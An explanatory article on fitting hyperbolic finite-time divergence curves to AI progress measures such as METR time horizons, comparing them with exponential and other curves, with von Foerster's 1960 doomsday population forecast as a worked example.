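# Fitting Finite-Time Divergence Models to AI Progress Data and Comparing Them with Other Curves

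## What a finite-time divergence model is, and the forecast that made it famous

A finite-time divergence model is an equation for a quantity that grows past every finite level before a definite date. The simplest example is y = 1/(t0 − t), where t is time and t0 is a fixed future date. As t approaches t0, the denominator shrinks towards zero and y rises without limit. The date t0 is called the divergence date, or the pole of the curve, and mathematicians also call this behaviour blow-up. No real quantity can follow such a curve all the way to t0, but people fit it to population, economic output and, more recently, measures of artificial intelligence. Some of them read the fitted t0 as the date of a "singularity", after which past trends are of little use for predicting the future.

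Two widely used measures of AI progress are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, places models on a single scale of capability, estimated from scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

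### Five curves

A diverging curve means little unless it is compared with more ordinary curves. Most of the curves people try take one of five functional forms (types of equation). In the table, t is time and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Equation | How its growth behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The quantity gains the same amount every year. |
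| Quadratic | y = a + bt + dt² | The yearly gain itself rises by a fixed amount every year. |
| Exponential | y = A·e^(rt) | The quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time never changes. |
| Hyperbolic | y = c + A/(t0 − t)^q | Growth speeds up so much that the quantity becomes infinite at t0. |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − tm))) | Growth looks exponential at first, turns at an inflection point tm and dies away below a ceiling L. |

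In the hyperbola, the exponent q controls how sharply the curve turns upward near the pole, and the offset c raises or lowers the whole curve. In the simplest case, q is 1 and c is 0. Growth that outpaces every exponential is called superexponential. The hyperbola is one example, but a curve can be superexponential without diverging in finite time. For example, e^(t²) is finite at every date t.

An exponential always takes the same time to double, whereas each doubling of the hyperbola y = 32/(t0 − t) takes half as long as the last. The hyperbola equals 1 when t0 is 32 years away and 2 when t0 is 16 years away, so that doubling takes 16 years. The next doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and the endless sum 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + ... comes to exactly 32 years. The time left to t0 is therefore always twice the next doubling time. If a quantity really follows 1/(t0 − t) and will next double in three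 years, its pole is six years away.

| Years elapsed | Years left to t0 | Hyperbola | Exponential that doubles every 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 28 | 4 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 2 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 31 | 1 | 32 | 3.8 |
| 32 | 0 | infinite | 4 |

The two curves differ by at most about 6 percent over the first 16 years, so they are hard to tell apart with noisy data that cover a single doubling. Sixteen years later, the exponential has reached 4 and the hyperbola has diverged. The rule that the pole is twice the next doubling time away holds only for q = 1. In general, the next doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/q) of the time left, which is half for q = 1 and about 29 percent for q = 2. With q = 2, a next doubling time of three years puts the pole about ten years away.

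Charts of such data usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. On this axis, exponential growth is a straight line, linear growth flattens over time, and a hyperbola with no offset still curves upward. If the horizontal axis shows the years left until t0 and is also logarithmic, the hyperbola becomes a straight line with a slope set by q.

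Most people choose the constants by least squares. Suppose we measure 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 at years 0, 8 and 16. The straight line 1 + t/16 passes through 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, so it misses only the middle point, by 0.1. The sum of the squared gaps, called the residual sum of squares (RSS), is 0.01. Moving the line down by 0.033 makes it miss all three points slightly but cuts the RSS to 0.0067. This is the least-squares line, because no other straight line has a lower RSS. The hyperbola and the exponential from the table above, without any adjustment, have RSS values of about 0.0044 and 0.0002 on the same three points.

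### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast from a diverging curve was about human population. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published it with Mora and Amiot in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science* in November 1960. The article started from the usual assumption in population biology that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, and their numbers follow a logistic curve. *Doomsday* suggested that humans might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population plays as a single team against nature. A larger population might then live better and grow faster.

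If the growth rate rises with population in this way, the result is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

which is the hyperbolic model with no offset and with k in the place of q. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the three constants by least squares. They got t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 percent, which is impressive for a three-constant formula and two thousand years of very rough demography.

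The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. He chose the day partly for that reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), which describes the forecast as "not entirely serious". The stated error was five and a half years either way, so the day of the week was certainly a joke. The article also prints the doubling time as 0.445 times the years left, but its own formula with k = 0.990 gives 0.50, which is the halving rule again.

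"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" defends its date by estimating how closely earlier people could have predicted it from the evidence of their day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and a reader in 1960 to within about 10. Most of this improvement comes from standing closer to the date, since the error is very roughly 15 to 25 percent of the remaining time in every case. The paper also points out that it extrapolates only 4 percent beyond its last observation. That is true in years, but its curve doubles a little under five times between year 0 and 1960 and then infinitely many times in the next 66 years.

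The interactive article *End of the world in 2026?* has an app that lets readers change the model's constants. Setting the pole around 2100 with k = 1.17 also gives a "reasonably nice fit". That fit is judged only by eye and is looser than the original, but it puts doomsday more than seventy years later.

### What happened to the forecast

For the middle of 2000, the equation gives a population of 7.0 billion. The time left is 2026.87 − 2000.5 = 26.37 years, which is 25.5 when raised to the power 0.99, and the population is 179 billion divided by that number. The table compares values calculated this way with United Nations estimates, as listed in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

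| Mid-year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual against the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% above |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 4% above |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 12% below |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | 38% below |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 72% below |

For three decades, the doomsday equation underestimated world population. It was still more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Umpleby's bibliography, *Papers on World Population*, lists follow-ups that include a 1975 paper on whether doomsday was on target and a 1987 paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The actual population fell below the curve in the second half of 1993. The World Bank series in *Population, Total for World*, a table from the US Federal Reserve's data service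 FRED, gives nearly the same crossing date as the UN figures. The equation gives 179 billion people a year before the pole, but only about 8.3 billion were alive on the predicted date.

The population did not fall below the curve until 1993, which makes the model look more accurate than it was, because population is an accumulated total and responds slowly to changes in its growth rate. The equation also gives a growth rate for every year, equal to 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the divergence date. For 1963 that is 1.6 percent, while the actual rate was 2.3 percent, the highest on record. For 1974 both rates are about 1.9 percent. After that the equation's rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, with some flat stretches, and by 1990 they were 2.7 percent and 1.8 percent. A comparison of growth rates could therefore have revealed the problem almost twenty years before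 a comparison of totals. In 1987 the population was still 7 percent above the curve, although its growth rate had been too low for thirteen years.

The cause was a fall in births. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts annual growth below 1 percent by 2020. According to Our World in Data, women had five children on average until the late 1960s, and the number has halved since. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.25. The assumption that a larger population grows faster, which had held up fairly well for two thousand years, stopped being true within a few years of publication. The 24 estimates could not have shown this coming, because they all came from the period when the assumption held.

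The choice of curve also caused much of the error. Some coverage of the anniversary, such as UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), wrongly describes the model as exponential. An exponential would have been far more accurate. One that starts in mid-1960 with the equation's own population and growth rate reaches 7.5 billion by mid-2026, about 9 percent below the actual population. That accuracy is partly luck, because the actual growth rate first rose above the 1960 figure and later fell well below it, and the errors largely cancelled. An exponential started at the 1963 growth peak would have reached about 13 billion by now, which is wrong but still usable for planning, unlike a forecast of infinite population.

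Von Foerster and his coauthors knew that their equation broke down outside its range. Their paper runs it backwards for fun and puts the first human, a population of one, about 200 billion years ago, several times any estimate of the universe's age at the time. They still described the date in dramatic terms, writing that on "doomsday" the clever population "annihilates itself" and that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to predict extinction, with "earnest and scholarly equations". The paper used the absurdity of t0 to argue that growth would have to stop and that people should stop it themselves. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to cut the birth rate to about half and bring the average family to just over two children. No one built one, but fertility has since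 fallen almost exactly to that level. The population is still growing, though more slowly each decade, and UN projections have it peaking in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion.

### From population to AI

Researchers applied the curve to technology as well as population long before the current AI boom. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) used a list of milestones from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, running from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He divided one by the number of years from each milestone to the next to get a rate of milestones per year. A hyperbola, 2.054/(2029 − t), fits these rates almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.999, although Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential. A similar list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov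 gave a pole in 2027, close to von Foerster's.

That R² is somewhat suspect. A numerator of about 2 means that each milestone arrives when roughly half of the time remaining before the pole has passed. People who list great events tend to space them in much this way, with many from recent centuries and a few from the distant past, and any such list will produce a hyperbola with a pole near the list-maker's own lifetime. Korotayev reads 2029 as a likely inflection point, after which development slows, rather than as the date of an explosion.

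The mechanism is a better reason to try the curve on AI. Von Foerster's hyperbola assumed that population grew faster as it got larger. *1960*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), adds technology to this feedback, with more people making more discoveries and discoveries supporting more people. It argues that the slowdown in births cancelled a singularity that had been on its way, and that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. Money buys computers, computers run AI systems, and if those systems do research that leads to better AI systems, the growth rate again rises with the level already reached. This is the old assumption about coalitions, with machines in place of people. Hindustan Times reports that AI was on many minds at the Vienna conference marking von Foerster's date, and describes the AI singularity as the point beyond which machines improve themselves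 at an ever faster rate. In a series such as METR's time horizon, this kind of feedback should appear as steadily shorter doubling times, and the hyperbola is the simplest curve on which they shrink to zero.

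## Preparing the series and choosing its scale

Doubling times can also shrink because of how someone compiled the data. Errors that grow or shrink along the series matter because they bend the curve. If every value is too high by the same factor, the curve sits higher on the chart, but its doubling times and its divergence date t0 stay the same.

### Which models, and which dates

A capability chart can show every model or only the record-setters, which beat everything released before them. People who care about the frontier usually choose the records. But a record is partly luck, and the effect of luck grows with the number of models competing. Suppose the models released in a quarter scatter around a typical value with a standard deviation of one doubling. On average, the best of two will be 0.56 doublings above the typical model, and the best of ten 1.54 above it. If the number of tested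 models rises from two to ten a quarter, the line of records therefore gains almost a full doubling even though the typical model is no better. A chart of all models has the opposite problem, because companies also release small, cheap models that pull the average down as they become more numerous.

Some models are also missing from the data. METR says its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. A series can also start too late. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* mentions a benchmark with only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of pace with any confidence.

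The choice of dates also affects the fit. METR published its horizons for GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026 and for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the second horizon was 12 hours, twice the first, and that the two models came out about two months apart. The doubling therefore took about two months by release date but 16 days by publication date. In a hyperbola with q = 1 and no offset, the time left before the pole equals the length of the last doubling, so these two points alone would put t0 in April 2026 by release date and on 8 March by publication date.

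Two points are too few to fit a hyperbola, but the example shows why release dates are a better choice than publication dates. Publication dates depend on METR's workload, and an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Release dates are also imperfect, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

### Counting papers

A count of papers on a topic needs a denominator, because the total number of papers may also be growing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), a notice from the preprint server arXiv, a common source for series on research output, reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Over that period, a topic that held a steady 2 percent of submissions would have gone from about 400 papers a month to about 800 without attracting a larger share of researchers' attention.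 If it had gone from 400 to 1,200, its count would have tripled but its share would have risen only by half. One published fit with a divergence date in 2034 uses a count of "emergent" papers, which needs the same adjustment.

Dividing by the total has drawbacks. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot diverge, and a hyperbola can describe it only for a while. The same notice also linked the flood of submissions to AI and described more "thin papers of narrow scope". Dividing by the total may not remove all of this effect, because AI researchers probably took up AI writing tools earlier than everyone else.

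The arXiv series also has a break on 1 October 2026, when the server began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose only about 1 percent. The cap affects only people who submit a lot, so it may reduce submissions much more in some topics than in others. An analyst can end the series in September or let the fitted curve jump by an unknown amount in October. Ending in September is safer for now, because the jump adds another constant to estimate, and with only two months of data after the break, it is hard to distinguish a drop in level from a bend in the curve.

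Many charts show a running total of papers, which keeps rising even when fewer papers appear each month. In much the same way, world population kept rising for decades after its growth began to slow. Summing also changes the shape of a hyperbola. If the monthly flow follows A/(t0 − t)^q with q above 1, the running total follows a hyperbola with exponent q − 1, the same t0 and an added constant. Fitting both series with q = 1 and no offset will therefore give two different divergence dates for the same papers.

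Another habit is to plot the total for the past 12 months and update it every month. This smooths out seasonal swings, but neighbouring points share 11 of their 12 months. If the monthly errors are independent and of similar size, the errors of neighbouring points have a correlation of 11/12, or 0.92. Five years of monthly data produce 49 such points, which contain about as much independent information as five separate yearly totals. Treating the 49 as independent makes the standard error of their average too small by a factor of about 3.3. The windows also turn a sudden jump in the monthly count into a year-long ramp, which looks like a period of faster growth that then stops. Dating each window by its last month instead of its middle moves every point, and therefore t0, by about six months.

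### Counting users

User counts have fewer data points and are defined less consistently. The figures below come from Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) and PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
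| October 2025 | Over 800 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users of OpenAI in all |
| October 2026 | Over 1 billion | Monthly users of Google's Gemini app |

The third row's figure can include people who use only OpenAI's other products, so the first three rows may not form a single series. Together they show three doublings in roughly two years, then growth of at most 50 percent over the next year. ChatGPT's own growth may have slowed more than this.

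A monthly count includes anyone who uses the product at least once in the month, so it is never lower than the weekly count for the same product. If a product has 800 million weekly users and a billion monthly users, switching from the weekly to the monthly count immediately adds 25 percent. Adding the companies' counts together counts many people twice. Companies also tend to announce user counts when they pass a round number, so "over 800 million" is a lower bound on a date the company chose.

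The choice of statistic matters even when one organisation measures everything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values its researchers' use of coding agents at list prices. Between September and October, daily use by the median researcher rose 62 percent, to $2,400, while use at the 90th percentile rose 105 percent, to $23,000. At those rates the median doubles in about six weeks and the 90th percentile in about four. Both figures are in dollars, so a change in prices or a switch to a more expensive model would change them even if the agents did the same amount of work.

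### How METR calculates a time horizon

Capability series need much more processing than counts of papers or users. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR has kept the basic method since.

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It times skilled professionals as they attempt them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For the 29 percent of current tasks that have no usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate. The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

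METR next fits a curve for the chance that the model completes a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, it redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

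With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, values close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts success on 70 percent of three-hour tasks and 30 percent of 48-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 48-hour prediction can't be checked against its data.

METR's time-horizon calculation does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's method does not assume the exponential trend shown on its chart.

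### How firm the newest points are

In March 2026, Alexander Barry tested the modelling assumptions in a note for METR. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was closest to the upper end of the task set.

| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
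| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour figure is odd because more successes on very short tasks would lower it. The formula assumes that a strong model passes nearly all of these tasks, so a few careless failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. The figure of 7 hours 11 minutes has a different cause, which is that Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

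The correction for task lengths is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80 percent of the experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. He could not rule out a correction from 0 to 60 percent for frontier models. Correcting the horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes would remove about 12 weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

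Most of these changes lower the newest horizons and barely change the older ones, so they remove upward curvature at the end of the series, where a hyperbolic fit depends on it. When METR corrected a modelling mistake on 3 March 2026, recent models' 50 percent horizons also fell, by up to 20 percent. Earlier models' horizons changed less, and those of the weakest models tended to rise. All of Barry's main alternatives stay inside METR's confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artifact.

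*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is more reassuring. It carried the uncertainty about human times through to the trend, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, even though a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The two analyses are compatible because a doubling time is an average over the whole series, which a few doubtful points at the end barely change. Those points matter more for a divergence date, which depends on whether the doubling times are shrinking, because they provide much of the evidence for that. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which cannot be determined from the public data.

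### What version 1.1 changed

In early 2026 METR replaced its original task set with version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. It also moved to different testing software, which made little difference to the results.

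| Period covered | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The long-run trend hardly changed with the new tasks, partly because METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023, but the recent trend became steeper. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. From the earlier of those GPT-4 versions to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the original tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones. Because the models were the same, the extra 1.2 doublings come almost entirely from the choice of tasks.

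Doubling times get shorter down both columns, as a hyperbola predicts, and this holds for the original tasks too. But the decline is steeper in version 1.1, and METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Some horizons rose between versions and others fell, so no single factor converts one version to the other. If old and new points are joined in one series, also fitting each version separately shows how much of the decline in doubling times remains.

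### The ceiling at 16 hours

Claude Mythos Preview is at the upper limit of what the series can reliably measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and gives no precise estimates beyond that length.

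The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. Treating the result as exactly 16 hours is a mistake because it flattens the end of the series if the true value is higher. Leaving it out discards the evidence that the model is probably better than its predecessors. The usual remedy is to treat the point as censored, so the fit scores each curve on the probability it gives to a value of 16 hours or more. A censored point still counts against curves that predict too low a value, but it cannot help choose between a curve that passes through 20 hours and one that passes through 50.

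METR has since published an updated analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Results on the open-ended tasks are weaker. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The longer tasks should raise the measurement ceiling, but their lengths are again estimates, and changing the tasks creates another break in the series.

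METR has also tried other measures. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. The first six models scored between $0 and $3,300. Zero has no logarithm, so this series cannot go on a logarithmic axis without an arbitrary adjustment.

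### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI models and the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall. They fitted the curve on some task families and checked its predictions on the rest. The curve's average errors were lower than those of METR-style models on all 12 scores.

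The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved at a steady rate would seem to progress quickly through the flat section and then slow down. The new estimates differ most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These are mainly models from the GPT-4 era, which are in the middle of the series and so affect its curvature.

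Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore tracks ability on these tasks well, but its values in minutes are less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond the current tasks. A flat stretch would make the time horizon appear to explode, and a steep one would make it appear to stall.

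Test scores have a similar problem. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The gain in percentage points was slightly larger on the shorter tasks, but the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. Analysts often prefer odds for bounded scores, because a rise from 98 to 99 percent halves the failures while a rise from 50 to 51 percent barely reduces them. Raw scores also have to flatten near 100 percent, which people can mistake for slowing progress.

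Converting a score to odds can, however, create a pole that the score itself doesn't have. Suppose a score rises linearly by 10 points a year, from 50 percent now to 100 percent in five years. Its odds are 1, 1.5, 2.3, 4 and 9 in successive years and then become infinite, following the exact hyperbola 10/(t0 − t) − 1. The inverse conversion can remove a pole. If y = 1/(t0 − t), then y/(1 + y) = 1/(1 + t0 − t), which passes smoothly through t0 with a value of 1.

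Taking logarithms does not remove a pole, but it makes the pole much harder to see. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. Linear growth of 15 points a year in the index would then correspond to exponential growth in the horizon, with a doubling every four months. If the horizon instead followed 1/(t0 − t), the index would rise by only about 43 points between one year and one day before the pole.

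Taking logarithms also changes which points most influence a least-squares fit. In version 1.1, an early GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes. In a fit to raw minutes, a 10 percent error in the Opus horizon adds about 8,000 times as much to the RSS as a 10 percent error in the GPT-4 horizon, while in a fit to logarithms the two errors add the same amount. Logarithms are usually the better choice because a fit to raw horizons mostly follows the last few models, whose horizons are the least certain.

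Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good vertical axis, meaning no unit that stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. On this view, benchmark data may show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If only the order is meaningful, a suitable choice of scale can turn any rising series into a straight line, an exponential or a hyperbola, so there is no answer to which curve capability "really" follows.

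The objection is weaker against a forecast of the measured quantity itself. Hours of human working time are a real unit, so no theory of capability is needed to ask when models will complete 100-hour tasks of METR's kind, though the answer applies only to such tasks. Naam estimates that index-based projections of the 80 percent horizon are 33 times longer than the tasks AI completes at that success rate inside OpenAI, and that the gap is growing, so the two series differ in shape as well as level.

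Even when measured in hours, a model's time horizon can be infinite without the model having infinite ability. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the success curve falls below one half, so a model that succeeds more than half the time at every length has no finite horizon. When Barry added random errors to the task lengths, one flexible curve for Opus 4.6 sometimes never fell to 50 percent.

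## Choosing candidate curves from the way growth might work

A least-squares program will fit almost any curve to a rising series, so the reasons for trying one curve rather than another have to come from somewhere else. The best reasons concern feedback, meaning the effect of a quantity's present level on its further growth. Most people start from the equation

dy/dt = k·y^r

where dy/dt is the amount y gains per unit of time and k is a positive constant. The power r sets the strength of the feedback, because each doubling of y multiplies the yearly gain by 2^r. If r is 0, the level makes no difference to the gain. If r is 1, twice the level brings twice the gain, so percentage growth stays the same. Above 1, percentage growth rises with the level.

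### From feedback to curve

Moving the y terms to one side of the equation gives y^(−r) dy = k dt. For r = 2, integrating both sides gives 1/y0 − 1/y = kt, where y0 is the value at time zero, so y = 1/(1/y0 − kt). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·y0), which is the divergence date t0. The table gives the solutions for five cases that all start at 1 and initially grow by 10 percent a year.

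| r | Curve | Solution | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1 + 0.1t | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.21 | 1.44 | 2.10 |
| 1 | Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 1.22 | 1.49 | 2.46 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.25 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 3 | Hyperbolic | 1/√(1 − 0.2t) | 1.29 | 2.24 | infinite since year 5 |

After two years, the highest value is only 8 percent above the lowest, although one of these curves becomes infinite three years later and another never doubles its yearly gain.

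*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives the solution for any power above 1. In the notation used here it is

y = [y0^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r−1))

The bracket shrinks steadily to zero, so this is the hyperbolic model A/(t0 − t)^q with q = 1/(r − 1). Setting r = 2 gives q = 1, r = 1.5 gives q = 2, and r = 1.1 gives q = 10.

Growth proportional to y cubed produces q = 1/2, though it is easy to get this backwards and expect a high power such as 1/(t0 − t)² or 1/(t0 − t)³. As a check, differentiating y = 1/√(t0 − t) gives ½·(t0 − t)^(−3/2), which is y³/2. Stronger feedback means a smaller q because the curve stays low for longer and more of its rise happens just before t0.

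The time left before the pole is q divided by the current growth rate. Suppose a quantity is growing at a rate that would double it every 131 days, METR's average for time horizons since 2023. Dividing 131 by ln 2 gives 189 days, so the pole is about 94 days away if growth is proportional to the cube of the level, 189 days away if it is proportional to the square, and more than five years away if r is 1.1. Fixing q at 1 for simplicity therefore largely determines the estimated date of the pole.

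Including the offset c is also an assumption about feedback. The curve c + A/(t0 − t)^q solves dy/dt = k·(y − c)^r, so growth depends only on the part of y above c. That could be reasonable for a count of papers in which a fixed number would appear every month anyway. A negative c means that growth depends on y plus some amount that the series does not record. If an analyst can't say what c might represent, the offset is probably there only to improve the fit.

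The value of r also depends on the scale. Squaring a hyperbolic quantity doubles its q and leaves t0 unchanged. Taking its logarithm gives a curve of the form a − b·ln(t0 − t), which also diverges at t0. If an index gains a fixed number of points each time the time horizon doubles, an analyst who believes that time horizons are hyperbolic should therefore fit this logarithmic curve to the index, rather than another hyperbola.

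Finally, the equation treats k as constant. This is doubtful for AI, because companies have been adding staff and chips every year. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after could come from feedback or from a budget that keeps growing. If the pattern continues, y follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is superexponential but does not diverge in finite time.

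### When superexponential growth has a date

That last example comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), in which Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, objects to treating all superexponential growth as hyperbolic. Treating it that way does no harm when dy/dt = k·y^r, because every r above 1 gives a pole. But feedback need not follow a power of y, so Ord replaces k·y^r with a general function f(y).

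If y gains f(y) per year, a small gain dy takes dy/f(y) years. Adding up these times from the present level y0 to infinity gives

t0 = ∫ dy/f(y), from y0 to ∞

The curve has a divergence date if this integral converges. Otherwise, y may still grow very fast, but it is finite on every date. The function f must also stay above zero as y rises, or growth stops. A weaker condition, that f(y)/y rises without limit, is enough for superexponential growth.

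The case f(y) = y·ln y falls between the two. The table shows how long successive doublings take under three kinds of feedback, starting from y = 2.

| Doubling | dy/dt = y | dy/dt = y·ln y | dy/dt = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.125 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.063 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.031 |
| All doublings together | infinite | infinite | 0.5 |

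With y·ln y, the doubling times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. The first thousand doublings take 6.9 units of time. The solution is y = y0^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Shrinking doubling times, the basis of several AI forecasts, are therefore not enough to imply a date of divergence.

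Ord suggests this could happen if y is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. He later found that Ray Kurzweil had made the same argument and preferred this form, despite Kurzweil's association with the word "singularity".

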